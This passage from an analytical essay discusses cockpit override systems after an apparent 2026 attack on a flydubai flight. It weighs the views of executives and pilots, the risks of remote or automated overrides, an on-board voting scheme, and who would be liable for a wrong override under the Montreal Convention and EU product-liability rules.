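The attack on flight FZ1073 in September 2026 renewed interest in overrides, but airline executives did not call for them. Payne and Plucinska report that Michael O'Leary, chief executive of Ryanair, said it was "very difficult to legislate" for a "mad person" in the cockpit. Carsten Spohr, chief executive of Lufthansa, said absolute safety does not exist and that mental-health screening is already robust. Their airlines would have to pay for new equipment, and Spohr's group owned Germanwings.

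They are right that no rule can exclude every dangerous pilot, which is a reason to consider protection that works after screening has failed. O'Leary has also said he would like Ryanair's Boeing 737s to fly with one pilot each, according to FLYER. Published accounts say flydubai's captain opened the door to the people who saved the aircraft, and a pilot flying alone would have had no colleague to do that.

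Some pilots were equally doubtful about technical solutions. *Flydubai Cockpit Attack* (Gupta, 2026) quotes Sam Thomas, president of the Indian pilots' union ALPA India, who said that very little can be done once a pilot decides to do something wrong. In Mint's *‘He was openly radicalized’*, the veteran pilot Alastair Rosenschein recommended closer screening of crews and securing the cockpit's emergency axe so that one pilot could not take it without the other knowing. Securing the axe would be cheap and hard to object to, but it would not stop an attack through the controls.

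An opinion article in Mint argued for more technical help because relying on the bravery of the people on board is risky. It also warned that hackers could seize an automatic or remote override and that a software fault could trigger one. The article left open the question of when software may overrule a pilot.

The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar’s heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety*, by the aviation adviser Satyendra Pandey, argues that an aircraft must either have no human controls or keep two pilots, because any arrangement in between gives one person sole authority. A link that allows control to be taken from a hostile pilot could also be used against a good one. This is a strong objection to control from the ground, but a weaker one to a vote on board, where no voter can act alone while all three are working. Once one pilot is injured or locked out, though, the vote can tie,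 and a rule that lets the computer break ties has the weakness Pandey describes.

### Who would answer for a wrong override

If a third voter wrongly pulls an aircraft up and injures passengers who are not wearing seat belts, the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable on most international flights. The airline owes each passenger proven damages of up to 151,880 special drawing rights (an international reserve unit), or roughly $200,000, even if it did nothing wrong. To avoid paying more, it must prove that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. Passengers can therefore claim without first working out whether a pilot or a computer made the mistake.

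The airline could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A new EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software, including AI, in products sold after 9 December 2026. To decide whether the system was defective, courts would have to judge how much safety people were entitled to expect from it. A wrong decision would not be enough to prove a defect, since even a well-designed system will sometimes make mistakes. Certification would help the manufacturer's case but would not generally prevent a claim.

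A company can take responsibility when its software counteracts the crew, even though, as Pandey correctly says, the automation itself cannot. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensation to the families of people killed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, where its MCAS software had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The pilots' position is much less clear. Existing rules give the captain both responsibility for the flight and final authority over it. An override would separate the two, so the captain could remain responsible for a manoeuvre he or she had tried to prevent. The first officer might also have to answer for siding with the computer, or for failing to. If leaving a control idle counted as a vote, the first officer could share the blame for a decision without knowing it had been made.

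Manufacturers would also face claims when the system failed to intervene. After a crash, families could argue that the third voter should have acted, and its recorded data might show that it had detected the danger. Such claims could push a manufacturer to make the system intervene more readily, while claims over false takeovers would discourage this. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by specifying in advance when the system must act, when it must not, and when the captain stops being responsible for what the aircraft does.
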